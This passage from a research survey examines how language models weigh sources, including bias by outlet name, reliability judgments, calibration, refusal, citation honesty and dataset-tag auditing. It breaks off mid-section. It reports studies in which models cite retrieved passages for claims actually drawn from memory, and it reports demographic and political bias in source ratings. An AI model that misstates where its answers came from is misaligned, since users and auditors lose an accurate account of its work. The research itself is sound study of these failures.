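*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour sources by name, separately from what those sources publish. The researchers gave 12 models two versions of a news story with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and products. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some sources, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on the ranking.

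When the content is identical, the name is the only sensible basis for a choice, so this test can't show how large a difference in content a name would outweigh. A second experiment used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from the political left, centre and right. The models chose one of three articles about each event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when the names were visible. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose, so part of the preference was for the outlet rather than the article.

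Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. But prompts that told a model what to look for worked well. In a test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. A model may apply a criterion named in the prompt more easily than it discounts an influence that the prompt describes only as bias.

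Khan and colleagues also tested whether the preferences come from how often an outlet's name appears near the words "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora. They found no link. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Counting co-occurrences can't distinguish praise from criticism, so the preferences could still come from what the training text says about each outlet.

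Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how strongly models prefer some sources over others in live web searches. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Ten of the models favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

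In other pairs, one result met one fewer requirement than the other. Models chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a source they preferred and the better result came from a source they avoided. They chose it 19% of the time when they were neutral about both sources, and 2% of the time when they avoided its source and preferred the other. These figures are medians across models and types of request, and they count only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two results.

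Source names affect which results models choose, but they do not account for all of the 68%. Hiding the source weakened the preferences, and putting a preferred source's name on the same result made models choose it more often. Some of the preference may also come from the content, because the researchers identified each model's preferred sources from the results it chose, and those results can have advantages that no listed requirement captures.

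Song and colleagues also show one way such a preference can arise. They trained models on pairs of better and worse results using direct preference optimisation, a common method. If one source supplied the better result more often, the models learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs could weaken an existing preference. Supplying information missing from the results also reduced the models' reliance on the source. This suggests the models use the source's name partly to infer missing facts, which is sound if their assumptions about the source are right.

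### Ratings of news outlets

Models can often tell a reputable outlet from a disreputable one. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without definitions, examples or a web search. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it considers reliable, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable.

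The researchers also compared the models' labels for 977 of the sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. All three models agreed with the ratings on more than 90% of the sites with high or low credibility. Of the sites with medium credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 405B called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash called about half unreliable. The models had only two labels to choose from, and neither was right for these sites, so the percentages show how strict each model is rather than how accurate it is.

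Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, all three models wrongly called right-leaning ones unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. A model might do this if it had learned that right-leaning sites are less reliable on average and applied that average to every site. Even if the average were correct, the judgment would be unfair to a right-leaning site with a good record.

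When asked for keywords to explain their ratings, the models gave terms such as "neutral tone" and "factual reporting" for reliable sites and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. The homepage words they named as decisive for unreliable sites included "trump" and "deep state". The later journal version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compares six models with experts and other people. It suggests that models may rely on word associations where a human rater would apply criteria.

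That is plausible, since a homepage doesn't show whether a site corrects its errors, which is one of NewsGuard's criteria. But the keywords are weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings, because models are poor at reporting what influenced their answers, as Zhou and colleagues found with suggested answers. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same homepages in a different tone and have the models rate them again.

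### Knowing a source's reliability and using it

A model that follows an unreliable source may have misjudged the source, or judged it correctly but not used that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues separated these two failures with the Learn2Discern benchmark in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*.

The researchers first asked a model for a number, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a named news site gave another figure and asked for its answer again. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability. The researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several rating systems. A model that took reliability into account should have moved its answer further for more reliable sites.

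The 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed their answers barely more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06. The researchers measured changes in the units of each question, so differences between questions may have hidden part of the effect. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing cases with the same question and the same degree of error. On this measure, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above chance.

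Reliable sites were wrong as often as unreliable ones in this experiment, so one could object that a model that knew the answer was right to ignore both. But in 43% of all trials, the model's first answer was wrong and the model changed it. Because a user's report of what a site said could be dismissed as hearsay, the researchers also told two of the models that a web search had produced the figure, and the results did not change.

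To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to move further for more reliable sites. Three correlations summarise the result:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating and the site's actual reliability score | 0.41 |
| Change in the answer and the model's own rating | 0.46 |
| Change in the answer and the site's actual reliability score | 0.089 |

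The models' ratings of the sites were moderately accurate, but their answers only partly reflected those ratings. If actual reliability affected the answers only through the ratings, the correlation in the last row should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19. The actual figure is lower, perhaps partly because the first correlation compares whole sites rather than single trials. The prompt told the models to use their judgments of reliability, so the 0.46 probably overstates how much they do so on their own.

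Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap with statistics. Models could often identify a flawed figure when asked, but still gave it weight when combining sources. The gap for sources doesn't seem to close as models become more capable. In Learn2Discern, larger and newer models were generally better at moving towards true claims, but not consistently better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

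These results do not necessarily conflict with the clear order of sources in *Whose Facts Win?*, because the tasks differ. That paper put two sources side by side, used broad types such as governments and individuals, and asked about facts the models could not know. Learn2Discern showed one site at a time, and all the sites were news outlets. Ranking a civil registry above an anonymous user is easier than ranking two news sites, and the ranking is easier to use when both sources are shown together.

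Including web addresses in the training text might improve what a model knows about each site without changing how it uses that knowledge. The repetition experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how a model combines sources, so a developer may need both source-aware training and fine-tuning.

### Trust that depends on the subject

A single reliability score per source is too simple, because a good medical journal is not an authority on computer vision. Models adjust for the topic to some extent. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose seminar readings, they chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health but only 19% on computer vision.

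*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far a source's good record on one subject leads models to trust it on others. Six models read about an invented village where two men had forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one man's explanation of a local event was to be true. He might, for example, blame a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground.

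In five of the six models, natural explanations scored 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points, but their ratings started near zero, which left little room for an effect. When Guan told the models they were villagers in a place where spirits exist, the ratings started much higher, and the gap between the two kinds of explanation remained in four of the five models.

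Limiting trust in this way is sensible, but the models may have given the better forecaster's record too much weight on natural explanations, because forecasting a river well is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. The weight also depended on how he explained his method. If he credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the same record counted for less on natural explanations in every model, by about 5 to 18 points.

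In another experiment, Guan had the models rate vague statements about the cosmos, attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible. The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, but when the statements used words such as "entropy", they mostly favoured the physicist. Both kinds of statement were meaningless, so neither speaker deserved more credit. The result suggests more directly than the keywords did that models match speakers with vocabulary, although there were only two statements of each kind.

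### When the name is only a bias

Bias is clearest when the prompt already gives the source's reliability or the full text to be judged. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave a reporter's reliability as 0.8, so the reporter's race should have made no difference. But the model declined to judge the report 46% of the time when the reporter was described as Black and 9% of the time when the reporter was described as white.

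When the model used the report, it gave slightly more weight to the Black reporter, treating the reliability as 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the white reporter. With the cases where it declined to use the report included, the figures were 0.69 for the Black reporter and 0.78 for the white reporter. An audit of only the reports the model used would therefore have found a small bias in favor of the Black reporter, the opposite of the overall result.

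Naming an author can also change how a model judges a text, even when it has the full text. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, from the University of Zurich (UZH), describes a study in which models assessed identical texts differently depending on the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. The university recommends running each evaluation twice, with and without the source. If the results differ, the name had an effect, but whether that effect is a bias depends on what information the name adds to the text.

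## Whether source-aware models are more honest about uncertainty

In theory, a model that can tell good sources from bad ones should be better at estimating how likely its own answers are to be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this in a model trained on real text with web addresses or document identifiers. The one direct test of calibration used an artificial language and found no difference. The most promising indirect result is MeCo's higher score on a benchmark of common misconceptions, but it appears at only one of four model sizes.

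### Three kinds of honesty

Honesty here could mean at least three measurable things: calibration, declining to answer, and truthfully reporting where an answer came from.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that "confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to its words, a figure it states, or the way it hedges. A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly in another, and users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

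A common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size nᵢ of each group:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A model can reach zero error by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as this equals its overall accuracy, but its confidence would then not help readers decide which answers to check.

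Declining to answer is useful only if the model does it selectively. A model that refuses every question makes no mistakes, so a high refusal rate means little unless we also know how accurate the model is on the questions it does answer.

A model can report where an answer came from by citing a document, stating that it answered from memory, or giving a probability for each source tag. Abbas and colleagues define "provenance honesty" as the share of claims whose origin a system presents truthfully.

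Models that get better at telling sources apart do not necessarily become more honest about uncertainty. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy at this task can improve while a model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether its answers are right.

### What reliable sources could add

Suppose 100 training documents address a question with two possible answers, A and B. Eighty are forum posts that give A, and 20 are encyclopedia pages that give B. A model that fits this text as closely as possible assigns A a probability of 0.8.

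Now treat each source as one witness. Assume that the forum is right 55% of the time and the encyclopedia 95%, that their errors are independent, and that A and B were equally likely to begin with. If B is true, the probability of this disagreement is 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275. If A is true, it is 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. Therefore

P(B) = 0.4275 / (0.4275 + 0.0275) ≈ 0.94.

Over many such questions, the model that fits the text would be 80% confident in answers that are right only 6% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), would be 0.60. Weighing the sources would reduce the score to 0.06, while giving every answer a 50% probability would reduce it only to 0.25.

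Training with web addresses doesn't by itself make a model more honest about uncertainty. Suppose four-fifths of the training text that matches a prompt comes from a forum that gives answer A, and the rest comes from an encyclopedia that gives answer B. Even if the model learns perfectly which source gives which answer, its best prediction for A when the prompt has no address is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as for a model trained without addresses. If the user adds the encyclopedia's address, the model answers B with near certainty, but the user has had to choose the source.

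To arrive at 0.94, the model needs to know that the forum is right 55% of the time and the encyclopedia 95%, which the addresses don't show. If the forum were right 90% of the time and the encyclopedia 60%, the same documents and addresses would give A a probability of 0.86. A model could estimate these rates by checking each source's other claims against the rest of its training text. The experiments with invented tags suggest that models do something like this, but they would then favour whatever claims most of that text repeats.

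A shared address also doesn't show whether the forum's users copied each other. If they had reached their answers independently, 15 posts would be enough to outweigh the encyclopedia when it is counted as one source.

Even a model that ignores reliability can be right by luck. If the forum had given ten different wrong answers, each in eight posts, the encyclopedia's answer would be the most probable, at 0.2. Krestnikov warns that this can distort experiments on contradictory data. When errors take many forms, the correct answer beats each of them in a one-to-one comparison, even if the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training text.

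### Direct tests of calibration and refusal

In the direct test, Higuchi and colleagues found that grammar models trained with and without labels were about equally well calibrated. They measured expected calibration error on strings without labels, using the probability of the next symbol as the model's confidence.

This is evidence that labels don't disturb calibration at the level of single symbols. We can infer little from it about the forum and the encyclopedia, because the artificial language contained no true or false statements. The labels identified grammars, and no grammar was more reliable than another.

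No one appears to have tested whether pretraining with source labels makes a model better at declining to answer. In their main experiments on citing from memory, Huang and colleagues scored answers and citation precision, but not confidence or refusals.

The closest result comes from *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025), which describes fine-tuning models to cite both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. One test used questions that neither the model's own knowledge nor its documents could answer. Two Llama 3 models with this training refused 28% to 29% of these questions, while the same models with other citation methods refused between 1.5% and 24.7%. The improvement over the best alternative is small, and the models still answered about seven in ten of the questions when they should have refused them all. The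 refusal rates cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't measure whether the models became more reluctant to answer questions they could have got right.

The missing experiment could use existing methods. Researchers could ask a MeCo model and an ordinary one about subjects on which good and bad sites disagree, compare their Brier scores, and measure each model's accuracy when it may skip a fixed share of the questions.

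### MeCo's score on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, measures whether a model favours true answers over false ones. It doesn't measure calibration or refusal, but a model that gave less weight to poor sources should do well on it. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the MeCo model scored 38.5 and the ordinary model scored 35.2.

Most of this gain does not require source information. Training the ordinary model on 80 billion more tokens raised its score to 37.8, and so did selecting better training documents. MeCo's remaining lead of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of 817 questions.

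Even the full gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

or about 1.7 points for each model. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 8.0.

That interval is probably too wide, because both models answered the same questions and only the questions on which they differed affect the comparison. If one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the gain would be just large enough to pass the usual test of significance. At 30%, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gain would not be significant. Partial credit for answers would also reduce the standard error.

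The other training runs are more informative:

| Parameters | Corpus | Ordinary | MeCo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 | −1.3 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 | +3.3 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 | −1.7 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 | +2.2 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 | +7.5 |

MeCo did better on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters and slightly worse at every other size. In the main experiment it also led at all nine checkpoints after the first, by 2.2 to 3.8 points, so the gain isn't limited to the final checkpoint. The gain at this size may be real, but a general improvement in judging sources should also appear in larger models.

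A higher score may not reflect better judgement, because a model that has learned less may simply have picked up fewer popular misconceptions. The ordinary model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training, and its score fell as training continued. The model trained with addresses on every document scored 41.0, although its average over all ten benchmarks was more than five points below that of ordinary training.

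The results for different kinds of label also fit poorly with the idea that the model recognises trustworthy sites. Random codes gave a score of 37.9, while full web addresses, which include the domain name, gave only 35.6.

In the KoCo experiments, Li and colleagues tested how naming a source in the prompt affected their model's score on TruthfulQA. The model scored 36.6 without a label, around 35 with labels for short-lived opinions on social media, and 40.4 with a label for an official FAQ page. The researchers conclude that the model has learned which kinds of source are factually reliable.

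The higher TruthfulQA scores can't be attributed to source alone, because the labels also differed in the type of content and how long it was likely to stay valid. The label with the highest score described a page of questions and answers, which is what TruthfulQA consists of, while a label for academic documentation raised the score only to 37.9. When the prompt had no label, leaving the source out of the labels during training barely changed the score (36.3 instead of 36.6).

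Li and colleagues also retested the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model and got 36.3, compared with the 38.5 that Gao and colleagues had published. Adding a web address to the prompt lowered the score slightly, to 36.1, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported an increase to 40.1. Differences in how the test is run can evidently change the score by about as much as MeCo's training did.

### How calibration arises and how later training damages it

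Ordinary pretraining already produces good calibration on many questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this by the fact that a badly calibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

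Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should find such a simple improvement if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it produces the first word. It needs the estimate by then because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin with different words, and the model has to adjust the probabilities of all of them from the first word.

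Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support this assumption with weaker proofs and with experiments. They asked models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters the same questions many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable when they reasoned step by step, as they expected from the theory, because a model may be unable to predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

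This mechanism makes a model match its training text, even where the text is wrong. In the example of the forum and the encyclopedia, a probability of 0.8 for A is perfectly calibrated to the text but badly wrong about the world. Good calibration on ordinary trivia suggests that the text is mostly right about such questions, so source labels can improve little there. Any benefit should therefore appear mainly on questions where many sources repeat the same error, and ordinary calibration tests may contain few of these.

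The training that turns a model into an assistant may also erase a benefit from pretraining. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, models that had gone through this training were not reliably calibrated, whatever the style of answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the problem to benchmarks, most of which give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so training for a high score encourages confident guessing.

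Developers may not notice the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No one seems to have measured the calibration of a model trained with source labels before and after later training, either.

Later training can also teach a model to decline to answer, without source labels. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of one point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely declined before this training. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from about 22% to 18%, while wrong answers fell from nearly 78% to 27%. This is a much larger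 change than anyone has shown with source labels, so a developer who mainly wants a model to admit ignorance has better evidence for rewarding that directly.

### Citing a page and using it

Even a correct answer can come with a false account of its origin. When Abbas and colleagues altered values in the retrieved passages for *Cited but Unused*, the four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages:

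| Model | Claims from memory with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 98% |

Readers can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation. In the Llama model, 15.9% of all claims in this comparison came from memory, compared with 15.4% of those with a citation.

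Provenance honesty was highest in the smallest Qwen model, probably because it had learned the fewest facts and had to rely on the passages. So this kind of honesty can get worse as a model learns more. The measurement is also easily distorted. An early version of the test left the original value in the passages' titles, where it was still available to the models, which roughly doubled the apparent number of claims from memory.

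Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory and flag them for the reader. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging pays only when the share of correct flags is above

1 / (1 + c).

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed claim, flagging helps only when the detector's precision is above 50%, and the best detector reached 45%. If a missed claim is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17% and flagging can help. In the most favourable case, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 46%, but this required flagging 35% of the claims.

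These models had no special training about sources. A model trained to cite from memory could in principle do better, by naming a training document whenever it had not used the retrieved passages. Huang and colleagues built a system that can cite either kind of source, but their scores don't show whether it cites the kind the answer came from. Changing the facts in its retrieved passages would test this. An honest system would cite a passage when it repeats the altered fact and a training document when it repeats the original.

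A system that reports its sources would have to identify what it used for an answer, which is harder than reporting what it knows. The best detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested compare a model's predictions with and without the supplied passages, so they mostly detect whether the model already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. If it had said "I answered from memory" whenever it knew the fact, it would have been wrong about its source in 87% of those cases.

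## Whether source-aware models are easier to audit

An auditor investigating a harmful answer wants to know which training data produced it and how to act on that finding. The auditor also wants proof, because the finding may lead a developer to discard an expensive dataset or lose a lawsuit. Tagging datasets during training quickly suggests a source and provides a way to block a dataset, but nobody has yet shown that a tag identifies the data that caused an answer.

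### Tags for whole datasets

Models still can't reliably cite single documents from memory. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave each dataset one tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. They argue that complex behaviour usually comes from a dataset as a whole, and that developers usually intervene at this level too, by reweighting or removing a dataset.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on four datasets: TOFU (questions about invented authors), ChatDoctor (medical questions), TruthfulQA and BeaverTails (harmful requests and responses). They then used reinforcement learning on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Both models had finished pretraining before the researchers introduced tags, so DebugLM can't trace what they learned during pretraining. For example, a novelist couldn't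 use it to check whether a model had learned from a copy of their book on the web.

Each training example appears in an ordinary form and a debug form. The ordinary form is a question x followed by its answer y. In the debug form, a special debug token d comes before the question and the dataset's tag s comes after the answer. The loss for one example is

L = −log p(y | x) − β · log p(y, s | d, x),

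where β sets the weight of the debug form. Users who leave out the debug token get an ordinary answer, while a developer who adds it gets an answer followed by a tag.

As in the training for document citations, the second logarithm is the sum of a term for the answer and a term for the source, here log p(s | d, x, y). During training, the answer comes from the tagged dataset, so the tag is always right. In use, the model writes its own answer and may draw on anything it has learned, but it still has to choose one of the tags.

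### Origin or resemblance

Mo and colleagues tested the tags on questions that they had held out of training. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier with one billion parameters to name the dataset from an answer alone. The table shows how often each was right:

| Dataset | DebugLM, Llama | Classifier, Llama | DebugLM, Qwen | Classifier, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 98.6% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 98.0% |
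| ChatDoctor | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| BeaverTails | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 84.8% | 92.1% | 90.2% | 96.3% |
| WMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 95.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 98.6% |

The classifier did at least as well on every dataset, although it played no part in producing the answers and had no access to what caused them. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require information about where the answers came from. The five datasets differ so much in subject and form that recognising the kind of text is enough to score well.

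The WMDP results suggest that this is what happened. Before this training, Qwen already answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the finished DebugLM version answered 78.2%. The model probably learned most of those answers in pretraining, yet it tagged every one as WMDP. The test counts this as perfect tracing because a tag is correct if it matches the dataset the question came from.

Mo and colleagues respond in several ways to the concern that their model, DebugLM, relies on surface features. In one test, they turned ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA questions into multiple-choice questions and told the model to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still mostly chose the right tag, while the comparison methods' accuracy fell sharply, to nearly 0% on TruthfulQA. This rules out some shortcuts, because a model that relied on the style of the answer would have failed, and so would one that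 tagged every multiple-choice question as WMDP.

But the comparison methods received only the answer, which was now one letter, while DebugLM also received the question. A question about a patient's symptoms points to ChatDoctor whatever form the answer takes. A fair test would give the classifier the question too.

DebugLM also did better than the comparison methods when the researchers replaced the single TOFU tag with 199 tags, one for each author, and split BeaverTails into 14 categories of harm. So the method isn't limited to a handful of very different datasets. The researchers also had a language model write new questions about the TOFU authors, and both DebugLM models tagged every question correctly. One question was which award the Chilean author Jaime Vasquez received for his true crime writing. Vasquez was made up for TOFU, so his name identifies the dataset and would also identify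 the author's tag.

In the most ambitious test, models trained on questions about single text fragments, each with its own tag, had to answer questions that needed two fragments. Mo and colleagues drew ten outputs for each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere among them. Llama succeeded on 99.6% of the questions and Qwen on 99.8%, compared with 95.8% and 94.5% for the classifier under the same rule.

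This rule doesn't penalize wrong tags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each output carries one tag, which names the first correct source 60% of the time, the second 20% of the time, and a wrong source 20% of the time. Over ten outputs, the chance that both correct tags appear is about 89%, and so is the chance that at least one wrong tag appears. An auditor who followed up every tag would therefore usually investigate a wrong source. When Mo and colleagues removed nearly all randomness from Llama's outputs, Llama's success rate fell to 82%.

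A developer with access to the model's probabilities could accept every tag above some threshold instead of sampling. Mo and colleagues say that the two correct tags receive most of the probability and unrelated tags hardly any, but they give no figures.

Llama answered only 30% of these combined questions correctly, and Qwen only 21%. In most cases, then, the models named both sources but failed to use their contents. This suggests that the tags follow from the question rather than from what the model relied on to answer it.

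### Blocking a dataset

DebugLM also lets developers block a chosen dataset. A developer puts the debug token and the dataset's tag in front of a question, and the model refuses if the question belongs to that dataset. To teach this, Mo and colleagues drew a random tag for each training example. The model was trained to give a standard refusal if the tag matched the example's dataset, and the normal answer otherwise. In tests, the models refused almost all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the other four.

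For blocking answers, it doesn't matter much whether the tag reflects cause or resemblance. A hospital that discovers errors in a medical dataset may want its chatbot to stop answering medical questions while someone fixes the data. But the model may then refuse questions it could have answered well from pretraining. This could be a serious drawback, and testing on five very different datasets can't show how often it happens. Blocking could also miss errors that the dataset caused in answers on other subjects. It doesn't remove anything from the weights either, so anyone who has a copy of the model can leave out the tag and get the answer.

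### An unexplained gain in accuracy

Mo and colleagues compared DebugLM in ordinary use with a model trained in the same two stages without tags. They expected to show that tags do no harm, but average accuracy on the five datasets was higher with tags, rising from 60.8% to 73.0% for Llama and from 52.6% to 84.5% for Qwen. On ChatDoctor, it rose from 34.9% to 82.3% for Llama and from 32.2% to 89.6% for Qwen.

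These gains are suspiciously large for a method that only adds a label at the end, and extra training on the answers could explain them. The ordinary and debug forms both contain the full answer, so the model trains on each answer twice per pass through the data. The training for blocking adds another copy whenever the random tag doesn't match, which happens four times out of five with five equally likely tags. The model therefore sees each answer up to 2.8 times per pass on average, compared with once in ordinary training. Mo and colleagues don't report giving the untagged model the same number of repetitions.

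The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. The models gained on the four datasets they learned by imitating answers, and most of those gains were large. On WMDP, which they learned by reinforcement, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3% for Llama and rose from 74.6% to 78.2% for Qwen. Qwen's 97.3% on TOFU is also hard to reach without training on the answers, since the questions are about fictional authors. Training the untagged model two or three times as long would show whether the explanation is right.

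Both models lost general ability. On MMLU, Llama fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and Qwen from 70.1% to 68.7%, and both also scored lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions. Mo and colleagues call these results comparable to the original models, which understates Llama's drop. The tags may not have caused the declines, because fine-tuning on five narrow datasets can lower general ability even without tags, and the comparison leaves out the model fine-tuned without them.

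### Estimating influence after training

An auditor can also study a finished model that has no tags. Training data attribution estimates, after training, which data influenced an output. The best-known tools are influence functions, which estimate how the model would have changed if one training example had been missing. If L(q) is the loss on the answer in question and L(z) the loss on a training example z, then removing z from n examples changes L(q) by about

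(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the two losses, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights change. A positive result means that z helped produce the answer.

Influence functions consider small changes around the trained model, so they can be badly wrong about removing a large group of similar examples. For example, a model with a single weight might learn the average of five 0s and five 10s, which is 5. Influence functions predict that removing one of the 10s will lower the average by 0.5, close to the true figure of 0.56. For removing all five 10s, the predictions add up to 2.5, but the average actually falls by 5, to zero. An auditor often wants to know the effect of removing a large group, because the same fact or falsehood may appear on thousands of pages.

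The amount of computation is another obstacle. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes practical methods, which approximate H or compress the gradients. Even when the calculation is feasible, the results can be misleading. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training text may score highly because of a feature that accompanies the one the auditor cares about. For example, if a model gives insulting answers about football, the highest scores might go to polite match reports. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

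### Checking the estimates by unlearning

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. They needed a model with public training data because influence scores mean little unless one can confirm that the model trained on the documents. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes it as one of the few models released in full (*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026).

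The researchers sorted the training documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They scored every sampled document with Chang and colleagues' method and averaged the scores within each category, because scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret. The sample contained about 10.5 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the corpus. The whole project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, about 24 times as long as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model took on a somewhat older chip.

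SocialIQA, the benchmark about social situations, depended on different text from the other three benchmarks. Across the 576 categories, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.22 or less, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The most helpful category for SocialIQA was customer support pages about literature. This surprising result may be due to the accompanying features that Sindlinger and colleagues warn about. These pages are short and full of "I" and "you", so the scores may reflect dialogue in general.

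To check the scores, the researchers had the model unlearn some of the documents. Unlearning here means further training that makes the model worse at predicting a chosen set of documents while keeping it good at predicting others. It stopped when the model predicted the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. For each topic, the researchers compared unlearning the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark with unlearning 200 random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three runs each, this gave 72 comparisons per benchmark:

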